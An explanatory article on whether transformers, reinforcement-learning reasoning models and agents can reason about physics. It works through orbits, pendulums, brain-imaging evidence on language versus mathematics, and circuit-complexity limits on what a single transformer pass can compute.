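# Can neural networks designed for language and games learn to reason about physics?

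## The two kinds of network and what counts as reasoning in physics

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by running it on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. Much of today's artificial intelligence is based on two designs published in 2017. Researchers at Google built the transformer to translate between languages, and it now underlies nearly all language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. DeepMind, an AI company in London, built AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

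Neither team was working on physics. Researchers are still studying whether systems built from these parts can reason about physics, and their published answers conflict, partly because they use terms loosely. Authors use "reasoning" for several different abilities, and "the model" for anything from a bare network given coordinates to a program that searches the literature and runs code.

### How a transformer works

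*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) laid out most of the steps that current models still follow. The text is first split into a sequence of tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The paper's English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that was 512 long in the paper's base model. Like the model's other parameters, these numbers are set by training. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on position. Without it, "the planet orbits the star" and "the star orbits the planet" would be the same input.

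Next comes attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Take the sentence "The comet rounded the star and then it faded." To continue it sensibly, a model has to connect "it" with "comet". For every token, an attention layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at "it" with the key at each token gives a score, and a function named softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The new vector at "it" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If training has produced matrices that give "comet" a weight of 0.8, most of what arrives at "it" comes from "comet". With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

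$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a range where its output hardly responds to small changes, which leaves gradient descent almost nothing to work with. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this.

The original model runs eight such calculations in parallel in each attention step, each with its own matrices, so that different calculations can pick up different relations between tokens. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. These two steps make up a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation. Most language models today have a single stack with many more layers.

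Attention links any two positions in a sequence in one step, however far apart they are. In a record of a planet's motion, an observation from a thousand time steps back is as directly available as the latest one. Earlier recurrent networks passed information along the sequence token by token, so they could link distant tokens only by preserving the information through every step in between.

At the top of the stack, the vector at each position becomes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the prediction at a given place can depend only on what came before. Next-token prediction, the main way of training a language model, adjusts the parameters to minimise

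$$L=-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to each token $x_t$ that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, since any text supplies its own answers. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

The same arithmetic works when tokens stand for things other than words, such as chess moves or a planet's horizontal coordinate rounded into one of several thousand bins. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on physical measurements, which are numbers without explanations, or on text, which contains centuries of explanations but relatively few raw numbers. Results from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

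### The AlphaZero recipe

AlphaZero instead uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every place on a grid and so suits a board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The network takes in a board position $s$ and outputs a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

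These outputs are quick guesses. Before each move the program refines them by tree search, which means simulating many short lines of play from the current position and scoring them. At each branching point it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as likely, and that have led to high values so far. The share of visits each move receives becomes its new probability. These new probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search covers replies that the quick guesses didn't account for.

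The training data come from self-play. The program plays both sides, choosing moves by search, until the rules settle the result $z$. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{T}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term pulls the estimate $v$ towards the actual result, the logarithmic term pulls the proposals towards the moves the search rated highly, and the remaining term, scaled by the constant $c$, keeps the parameters from growing large. A better network improves the next search, which then provides better targets for training the network. The training uses no human games. It is reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for outcomes instead of by imitating examples.

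AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, concludes from the results in chess, shogi and Go that these games do not need different kinds of program. That is fair, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the method transferred to the other games while the knowledge of chess did not.

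The method also had two advantages that physics does not always offer. The rules of chess determine exactly which position follows each move, so the program can simulate real games, and they also determine who has won. A physicist looking for an unknown law has no such simulator, because building one would require knowing the law. But when a textbook problem has a known answer, a program's result can be checked against it, much as the rules of chess determine the winner.

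### Reasoning models and agents

That referee is what language models took over. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents the procedure in detail. The company began with a language model already trained on text and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers and the format. The reward $r_i$ of each attempt then became a relative score,

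$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and, ignoring format, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. DeepSeek supplied no worked human solutions at this stage.

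During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and began to include checks and new attempts. A language model trained in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers is called a reasoning model. Writing out the steps helps because each one becomes part of the input for the next, so the model does not have to fit a long calculation into one pass through its layers.

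Tree search has been harder to transfer from games to language. DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style search and reported that it did not work well. *DeepSearch* (2025) used search in training a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which averaged 62.95% across a set of mathematics tests at less than a fifth of the computing time. The part of AlphaZero's method that current reasoning models certainly share is learning from the outcomes of their own attempts.

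OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, belongs to the same family. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026) describes one change to the transformer itself, a loop that sends tokens through the same block of layers several times. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers say they limited the loop's use.

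The last addition is tools. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with a "harness", the software that gives it access to tools. The machine learning writer Raschka describes how a developer can train a model for such work. The harness gives the model a task and a screenshot. The model outputs an action, such as a click or a key press, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and that outcome serves as the reward. An agent that can run code can compute an orbit by writing a short program that moves the planet forward in small time steps, running it, reading the numbers and fixing any errors, so the network itself need not do the arithmetic.

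### Six abilities in one orbit

Reasoning in physics includes several different tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. A planet of mass $m$ circling a star of mass $M$ at distance $r$ illustrates the differences.

*Recalling a law* means producing Newton's formula for the gravitational force, $F=GMm/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant of nature. The formula appears in many textbooks, so a model trained on text has had many chances to learn it.

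*Turning a situation into equations* is harder to look up. "A planet circles a star like the Sun at four times the Earth's distance; how long is its year?" contains no equation. Somebody has to decide that the star can count as fixed, that other planets pull too weakly to matter, that the orbit is a circle, and that gravity supplies the force that keeps the planet on it:

$$\frac{GMm}{r^2}=\frac{mv^2}{r}$$

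where $v$ is the planet's speed. Most of the skill lies in what to leave out, and flawless algebra afterwards will not repair a bad choice.

The next ability is *deriving and calculating*. The planet covers the circumference $2\pi r$ in one period $T$, so $v=2\pi r/T$, and substitution gives $T^2=4\pi^2r^3/(GM)$. With $T$ in years, $r$ in Earth–Sun distances and $M$ in solar masses, this becomes $T^2=r^3/M$. For $r=4$ and $M=1$, the planet's year lasts 8 Earth years. Because a program can check that number, this ability is the easiest of the six to reward and test.

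*Predicting a new case* shows whether the system has learned the law or only a pattern that agrees with it. In the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that $T^2=r^3$ for the planets of the solar system, which works for all of them because they orbit the same star. For a planet at $r=4$ around a star twice as heavy as the Sun, Kepler's pattern still gives 8 years, but Newton's law gives about 5.7. A test that stays within the solar system cannot tell the two apart, so the value of a test depends heavily on how much its new cases differ from those the system learned from.

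*Inferring an unknown law from data* means working backward from a list of positions at regular times. Differences between positions give velocities, and differences between velocities give accelerations. Comparing accelerations at different distances then shows that the acceleration drops to a quarter when the distance doubles. This comparison requires observations at more than one distance. On a single circular orbit the distance never changes, so a force that falls with the cube of distance, or even one that grows with distance, fits every observation as well as Newton's if it has the right strength at that radius.

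*Choosing a question worth asking* comes before all of this in actual research. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated how the other planets slowly turn Mercury's elliptical orbit. He found a small additional turning that Newton's law did not explain, which later measurements put at 43 arcseconds per century. Such a small discrepancy would have been easy to ignore. Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915.

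Chandra and colleagues, most of them theoretical physicists, similarly say that the main aim of their field is to construct theories. Physicists must then find the right questions and turn them into concrete calculations, so a checkable answer appears only late. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details that a human might find uninteresting. They could not quantify this impression and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

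### Can represent, will learn, can do

Three further questions apply to all six abilities, and papers often conflate them: whether the architecture can represent a physical law, whether training on given data will produce that representation, and whether a whole system with tools can do the work.

Representation concerns only whether an architecture has some setting of its parameters that computes the right output. Networks of moderate size can closely approximate Newton's gravitational force over a limited range, because the force is a smooth function of two masses and a distance as long as the bodies stay apart. But *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cautions that the existence of a solution does not guarantee that standard training will find it.

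The standard illustration is parity, which means telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single digit changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) links the difficulty of learning parity to this sensitivity, and argues that theories of what transformers can express do not explain what they learn in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes its output. It also proves that functions with no such strings, including parity, are unlearnable.

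The result of training depends on the data and on the learner's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the data allow several. The single circular orbit, for example, is consistent with many force laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem that if any function at all could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than another. A learner that succeeds in physics must therefore be biased towards the kind of rule found in physics.

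Many researchers hope that a network trained to predict accurately will develop a world model, an internal representation of a system's state and the rule by which that state changes. For the planet, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the rule is Newton's. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a stricter test. The network must use the representation to compute its output, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it turns a camera picture into a position on a floor plan and steers by that position. The representation must also not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. If the input already lists the planet's coordinates, finding them inside the network proves very little.

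Researchers use a probe, a simple model fitted to a network's internal activity, to test whether a given quantity can be read from that activity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version. If $h$ is the vector of activity at some layer, fitting a linear probe for the planet's distance from the star means finding weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w\cdot h+b$ close to the true distance. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it; as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the information may be left over from earlier processing. Vafa and colleagues therefore examine behaviour instead. They retrain a network on a small new task and study how it extrapolates. By that test, a transformer that predicted simulated orbits almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law.

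A whole system, such as an agent, can work around a gap of that kind. It can take the law from the text it was trained on, write a program that applies it and compare the output with a known case. Chandra and colleagues gave agents of this sort 50 unpublished research problems, and the best agent solved 49. The transformer trained on orbits had only coordinates to learn from, with no written physics and no way to run code, so its failure is evidence about what training on trajectories produces. The agent's score measures what a model can do when it has been trained on the literature and can run code.

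## How the structure of language differs from that of mathematics and physical law

Language, mathematics and physical law differ in structure, but not all of the differences support the common objection that language models are the wrong kind of system for physics because they were made for language. The objection draws on the fact that a text can have several equally good translations, each meaning roughly what the original meant, while a calculation in physics usually has one right answer.

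### Four differences between sentences and equations

Much of language is conventional. English speakers say "planet" and Hungarian speakers say "bolygó", and neither word suits planets better. Word order also varies. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson report in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that about 47% of languages use the order subject, object, verb, as Japanese does, and about 41% use the English order of subject, verb, object. Mathematical notation is conventional too. Newton marked a rate of change with a dot, and Leibniz used a fraction. But once people have agreed on the symbols, they can't choose what follows from them. If a force falls with the square of the distance, doubling the distance reduces it to a quarter in every notation.

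Language also allows ambiguity. "Water" can mean a drink or something one does to plants, and listeners rarely notice because the context makes the meaning clear. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that this is useful, since speakers can leave out what listeners already know and reuse short words. They mention an artificial language that was designed to remove ambiguity but was too complicated for people to learn. Mathematics uses stricter rules to be exact. Someone who hears "two plus three times four" might answer 20 or 14, but $2+3\times4$ is 14 because multiplication is done first by convention. In physics, the letter $T$ can stand for a period, a temperature or a tension, but it must keep one meaning throughout a derivation.

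Replacing a word with a near-synonym usually preserves the sense of a sentence. A pendulum that swings back "quickly" also swings back "rapidly". Small changes to an equation are rarely so harmless. If a pendulum of length $L$ hangs at a small angle $\theta$ from the vertical, its motion follows

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=-\frac{g}{L}\,\theta$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of a falling body, about 9.81 m/s². The minus sign means that the pendulum always accelerates back towards its lowest point. With a plus sign, a one-metre pendulum released at 1° would be at about 11° a second later and still speeding up. That is how a pendulum on a rigid rod behaves when it starts almost upside down. Language has words with this power, "not" above all, so the difference is one of degree, but in an equation almost every symbol matters that much.

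Next-token prediction penalizes uncertainty about a sign no more than the same uncertainty about a synonym. A model that splits its probability evenly between "quickly" and "rapidly" has a training loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, at that token, the same as if it split evenly between plus and minus. Training that rewards correct answers does distinguish the two cases, because a wrong sign usually makes the answer wrong and a synonym does not.

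Finally, language is locally redundant. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". Both "keys" and "are" mark the plural, so a listener who misses one can still tell from the other that the subject is plural. Languages also tend to keep related words close together. Fedorenko and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 languages in which related words were closer together than in scrambled versions of the same sentences.

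A derivation is less protected against errors than ordinary language, because its fortieth line may depend on a sign in the second that nothing nearby repeats. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Checking helps, but the check can be wrong too. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts how the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, working with Einstein in 1913, found equations close to the right ones for general relativity but mistakenly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. The two men abandoned the equations, which delayed the theory by two years.

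### Shared structure, and papers that mix the two

Sentences and formulas both build larger units out of smaller ones, and the grouping affects the meaning. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, pair "(cute cat) sleeps" with $(2\times3)+1$, and "cat (deeply sleeps)" with $2+(3\times1)$. Both systems are also recursive, meaning that a unit can contain another of the same kind, such as a clause within a clause ("the astronomer who saw the comet that faded") or a bracket within a bracket. A network that tracks nesting in sentences therefore already does something that formulas also require.

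A physics paper uses equations for the derivation and sentences to explain what the symbols stand for and when the equations apply. Without ordinary English phrases such as "for small swings" and "neglecting air resistance", a reader could apply a correct formula to a case where it fails.

Even the equations depend on physical meaning. Suppose the temperature on a metal plate is $T(x,y)=k(x^2+y^2)$, where $k$ is a constant, and somebody asks for $T(r,\theta)$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $\theta$ is the direction. Many physicists would write $kr^2$, because to them $T$ means the temperature at a place, whatever coordinates label it. A mathematician may take $T$ to be the rule "square both inputs, add them and multiply by $k$" and write $k(r^2+\theta^2)$. To a physicist that is nonsense, because it adds an area to a pure number. Redish and Kuo (2014), in *Language of physics,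 language of math*, argue more generally that scientists make meaning with mathematics differently than mathematicians do. *Students' Experience of Cultural Differences Between Mathematics and Physics* (2024) describes a similar teaching model, in which physics and mathematics are inseparable at every stage, so students do not simply translate a physical problem into mathematics and then calculate.

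### What a physical law must satisfy: the pendulum

A mathematical theorem has to follow from its axioms. Mathematicians can prove valid theorems about planets attracted by a force that falls with the cube of the distance, although no such planets exist. A law of physics must also have consistent units, respect the symmetries of the situation, agree with conservation laws and match experiment. The pendulum is a simple system that illustrates all four requirements.

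Take a small weight of mass $m$ on a string. At angle $\theta$, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force $mg\sin\theta$. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, gives

$$mL\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=-mg\sin\theta$$

The mass cancels. For small angles, measured in radians, $\sin\theta$ is very nearly $\theta$, which leaves the equation with the minus sign given earlier. If the weight starts at rest at angle $\theta_0$, the solution is $\theta=\theta_0\cos(\sqrt{g/L}\,t)$. One full swing takes as long as $\sqrt{g/L}\,t$ needs to grow by $2\pi$, so the period is

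$$T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

For $L=1$ m this is about 2.0 seconds. Now exchange two letters:

$$T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}$$

This version uses the same symbols, fits into the same sentence and looks just as much like a textbook formula. But dividing metres per second squared by metres gives $1/\text{s}^2$, and the square root of that is $1/\text{s}$, so the formula yields 19.7 "per second" instead of a time. It also wrongly implies that longer pendulums swing faster.

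Checking units will not catch every mistake. The formula $T=\sqrt{L/g}$, which omits the $2\pi$, has the right unit but gives 0.32 seconds, which timing a real pendulum would show to be wrong. Symmetry catches other errors. A pendulum behaves the same way on the left as on the right, so replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ must leave the equation of motion unchanged. The equation passes this test because both sides change sign, but it would fail with an extra term in $\theta^2$. Conservation of energy rules out the plus sign, which would make a weight released at rest at 1° climb higher on the same side without the energy to do so.

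The mass cancelled in the derivation because the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Mathematics doesn't require this equality, which is known only from experiment. According to Zahavy, Newton confirmed it with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and the physicist Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. The small-angle step also makes the formula less accurate for wide swings. At a swing of 60° to each side, the true period is about 7% longer than the formula gives.

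These checks give physics a kind of redundancy that a single line of algebra lacks. A system that applies them can catch many of its own errors, even when the wrong formula looks as natural as the right one.

### Language and mathematics in the human brain

People have long disagreed about whether mathematics grows out of language. The linguist Noam Chomsky described mathematics as an abstraction from linguistic operations, while Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Amalric and Dehaene (2016) studied this question in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. Participants heard a short statement, thought about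 it for four seconds, and judged it true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about general knowledge, such as the treatment of debtors in ancient Greece.

The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements correctly. The comparison group managed 64% on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%. Thinking about mathematics activated areas on both sides of the mathematicians' brains that also respond to simple calculation and to the sight of numerals. These areas had essentially no overlap with those for understanding sentences. Difficulty did not explain the result, because easy mathematical statements still activated the same areas more than hard general-knowledge ones. A very small overlap appeared in one part of the left frontal lobe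 when the researchers averaged across people, but it was not significant in individual scans. The language areas did respond while participants were listening, so the separation applies to thinking about a statement rather than hearing it.

This arrangement does not come from long training. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children from the end of preschool to second grade and collected 149 scans at ages 5 to 8. An adult-like network for mathematical statements was already present at the first scan.

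Fedorenko and colleagues reviewed several kinds of existing evidence. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still solve mathematical problems and reason logically. In healthy people, the brain's language areas are largely inactive while they do mathematics, solve logic problems or read computer code. Deaf children who grow up without access to a sign language can still learn mathematics, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have near-typical language despite intellectual disability.

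In another review, Mahowald and colleagues apply this division to language models. They call knowledge of a language's rules and patterns "formal linguistic competence" and the ability to use language to achieve things in the world "functional linguistic competence". A model can write a grammatical sentence about a pendulum with formal competence alone, but it needs functional competence to get the period right. They concluded that language models had largely mastered formal competence in English but were inconsistent in functional competence, and they warned against taking fluency as proof of thought. The warning still holds, but their assessment of performance predates today's reasoning models.

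Some researchers dispute this account of the brain. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that critics object to its heavy reliance on fMRI. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately in children. Even so, patients with aphasia who can still do mathematics are hard to explain if adult mathematics needs a working language system.

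### Does a design for language rule out physics?

The objection to language models in physics can now take a more exact form:

1. Language and physical law differ in structure.
2. Researchers designed the transformer for language.
3. A network designed for one kind of structure cannot learn another.
4. A language model trains only on language.
5. In people, language and mathematics depend on separate brain systems, so a model of language lacks the part that does physics.

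Language does differ in structure from mathematics and physical law, and Vaswani and colleagues did have translation in mind when they designed the transformer. The other claims in the argument that a language model cannot learn physics are much weaker.

The purpose a network was designed for does not determine what it can learn. Attention works on any tokens, whether or not they stand for words. Transformers do have limits on what they can compute, but these come from their arithmetic and would be the same if Google had designed them for astronomy. Design still matters because it influences a network's inductive bias, and a bias that suits sentences may suit orbits badly. The failure of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it has to be tested by experiment.

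Language models train on more than language in the sense that matters here. Their text includes proofs, computer programs and tables of measurements, and the brain's language areas barely respond to much of this material. A model best predicts what follows "132 − 129 =" by subtracting, and the last line of a worked pendulum problem by finding the period. Mahowald and colleagues themselves say that people convey much scientific knowledge through language, so a model can learn it from language even though the knowledge isn't linguistic.

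The comparison with the brain is weak evidence because a transformer has a different origin and physical make-up. Researchers can also examine the models directly. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron, a single unit in the feed-forward layers, contributed to the difference, and kept the top 0.1%.

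Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. When the team disabled the selected neurons by replacing their activity with that from the other prompt, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on the rest. Disabling language neurons lowered reasoning accuracy by less than 0.5%. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not produce the pattern.

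Kisako and colleagues found a similar division in five smaller models by tracing circuits, the sets of connections that matter most for a task. The models used similar circuits to calculate $2\times1+3$ whether the problem was in numerals or in words, but different ones when they only had to spell out the expression. They also used largely separate circuits to work out the grouping in a sentence and in an arithmetic expression, even though the structures matched. Hanna and colleagues got a more mixed result with five models and ten tasks. Circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with those for reasoning and facts, but they also overlapped little with one another, so no single language network appeared. However, these circuits could stand in for one another better than they could for the circuits used in the other tasks.

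So training on text can produce parts that specialise in reasoning, without anyone designing them. If the analogy with the brain is valid at all, it now counts against the objection. How well those parts reason is a separate question. The physical tasks used by Han and colleagues involve everyday judgements, such as whether a calm lake or ploughed earth reflects more sunlight, and none requires deriving a physical law.

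### Physics at second hand

One version of the objection still holds because it concerns the data, not the network. Someone who doubts the pendulum formula can test it by timing a weight swinging on a string, but a model trained on text has only what people wrote down, which includes their mistakes and leaves out whatever nobody thought worth recording. *Large Language Models* (2023) traces one form of this worry to Bender and Koller, who in 2020 distinguished mastery of linguistic form from a grasp of the meaning outside language.

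Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a language model could have come up with the assumptions behind general relativity. He grants that language models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and increasingly good at deduction, which draws conclusions from premises. He thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the theory. But the data gave little reason to look for those assumptions, because Newton's law was extremely accurate and astronomers blamed the odd motion of Mercury on an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein started instead by imagining a person falling from a roof. He realised that this person would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks this step drew on bodily experience and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. He proposes training AI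 in simulated worlds where it can act and see what happens.

This is a plausible account of how Einstein worked, but it doesn't prove that no other route exists, since it rests on one discovery and largely on Einstein's own recollections. Einstein had not fallen from a roof either, but imagined it. His idea explained why all bodies fall with the same acceleration, a fact that had been in print for centuries. Physicists also get most of their data from others. Einstein, for example, relied on astronomers' published figures for Mercury's orbit.

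If every written source repeats the same error about nature, a model that has only text may find an inconsistency, but it cannot observe nature to check. An agent that can run programs can do more, because a simulation can reveal consequences that nobody has worked out. But a simulation follows the laws its programmers gave it, so only measurement can show whether nature departs from those laws.

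## What theory says a transformer can compute

A transformer runs through the same layers once for every token it writes, however hard the question is. Theorists have used this fact to work out which problems it can solve in a single pass and how much more it can do by writing out intermediate steps. Their theorems are about the best possible parameters, so they give an upper limit on what trained models can do but don't show how close any trained model comes to it.

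### A single pass is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which is defined using circuits. A circuit passes bits (zeros and ones) through simple gates, with no loops, until a last gate gives the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which test whether at least, or at most, $k$ of the inputs are 1. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it for every input length $n$, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of $n$ and the depth, the longest chain of gates from input to answer, never exceeding a fixed limit.

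Parity, the even-or-odd problem described earlier, is in TC⁰. For five digits, a row of threshold gates tests whether the number of ones is at least 0, at most 0, at least 2, at most 2, at least 4 and at most 4. A row of AND gates turns these results into "exactly 0", "exactly 2" and "exactly 4", and an OR gate combines them. A million-digit string needs much wider rows, but still only three.

Tracking the cups in a shell game seems to be harder. Five cups stand in a row, somebody swaps two at a time, and the task is to work out where each cup is after $n$ swaps. The order of the swaps matters, so counting isn't enough. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so the depth grows with $n$. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), researchers widely conjecture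 that this kind of problem lies outside TC⁰.

A transformer resembles a shallow circuit because its number of layers is fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins these circuits together. Attention takes a weighted average over all positions, and averaging $n$ numbers requires threshold gates. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Processing all positions at once lets engineers train transformers on enormous amounts of text, but it also keeps the computation shallow.

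The proof assumes that each number inside the network has at most about $\log n$ bits. That is enough to label every position, since 20 bits can distinguish a million of them. Real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. If the number of bits never grows with the input, the upper bound drops to AC⁰, the class without threshold gates, and the transformer cannot compute parity for long strings. Some earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision, which no computer has.

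The theorem is also about exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. Combining 1,000 swaps in pairs takes only ten rounds, which a network with a few dozen layers may be able to carry out. If the conjecture about the cups is right, no fixed network can follow every possible game, but a large one may still follow every game that people actually play.

### Which of the limits are proved

The relevant classes form a chain, in which each contains the one before it:

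$$\mathsf{AC}^0\subsetneq\mathsf{TC}^0\subseteq\mathsf{NC}^1\subseteq\mathsf{L}\subseteq\mathsf{P}$$

NC¹ lets the depth grow with $\log n$ but restricts each gate to a few inputs. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$. P contains those it can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of $n$ steps. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but they haven't proved that any later class in the chain is smaller than the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ could even equal P.

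Most of the specific limits that Merrill and Sabharwal list therefore depend on an assumption. For example, checking whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence is beyond a single pass only if TC⁰ differs from P. General planning is beyond a single pass without any such assumption. It is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and a theorem from 1965 shows that some problems solvable with that much memory cannot be solved with logarithmic memory, which is enough to simulate these circuits.

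Several results from autumn 2026 address related questions, but none proves that TC⁰ differs from P. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The refutation has no direct implications for TC⁰, but it is a reason to trust widely held conjectures about complexity somewhat less.

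In November both companies' systems proved another major conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The proofs show that polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with all the minus signs in its formula changed to plus. The permanent is also on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, but the proofs don't settle whether one pass of a transformer can compute it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that circuits that work on bits may be much stronger than circuits that can only add and multiply, and that the proof provides no technique for dealing with circuits that work on bits.

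Known lower bounds on the size of unrestricted bit circuits are still very weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two mathematicians found a new bound in an OpenAI model's paper on matrix multiplication. Deciding whether all $n$ items in a list are different requires a circuit of size at least $n$ times a power of $\log n$, the first such bound above linear for a non-trivial problem. Ruling out polynomial-size circuits would require a bound larger than every power of $n$. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether TC⁰ equals P.

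### Written steps and the three-body problem

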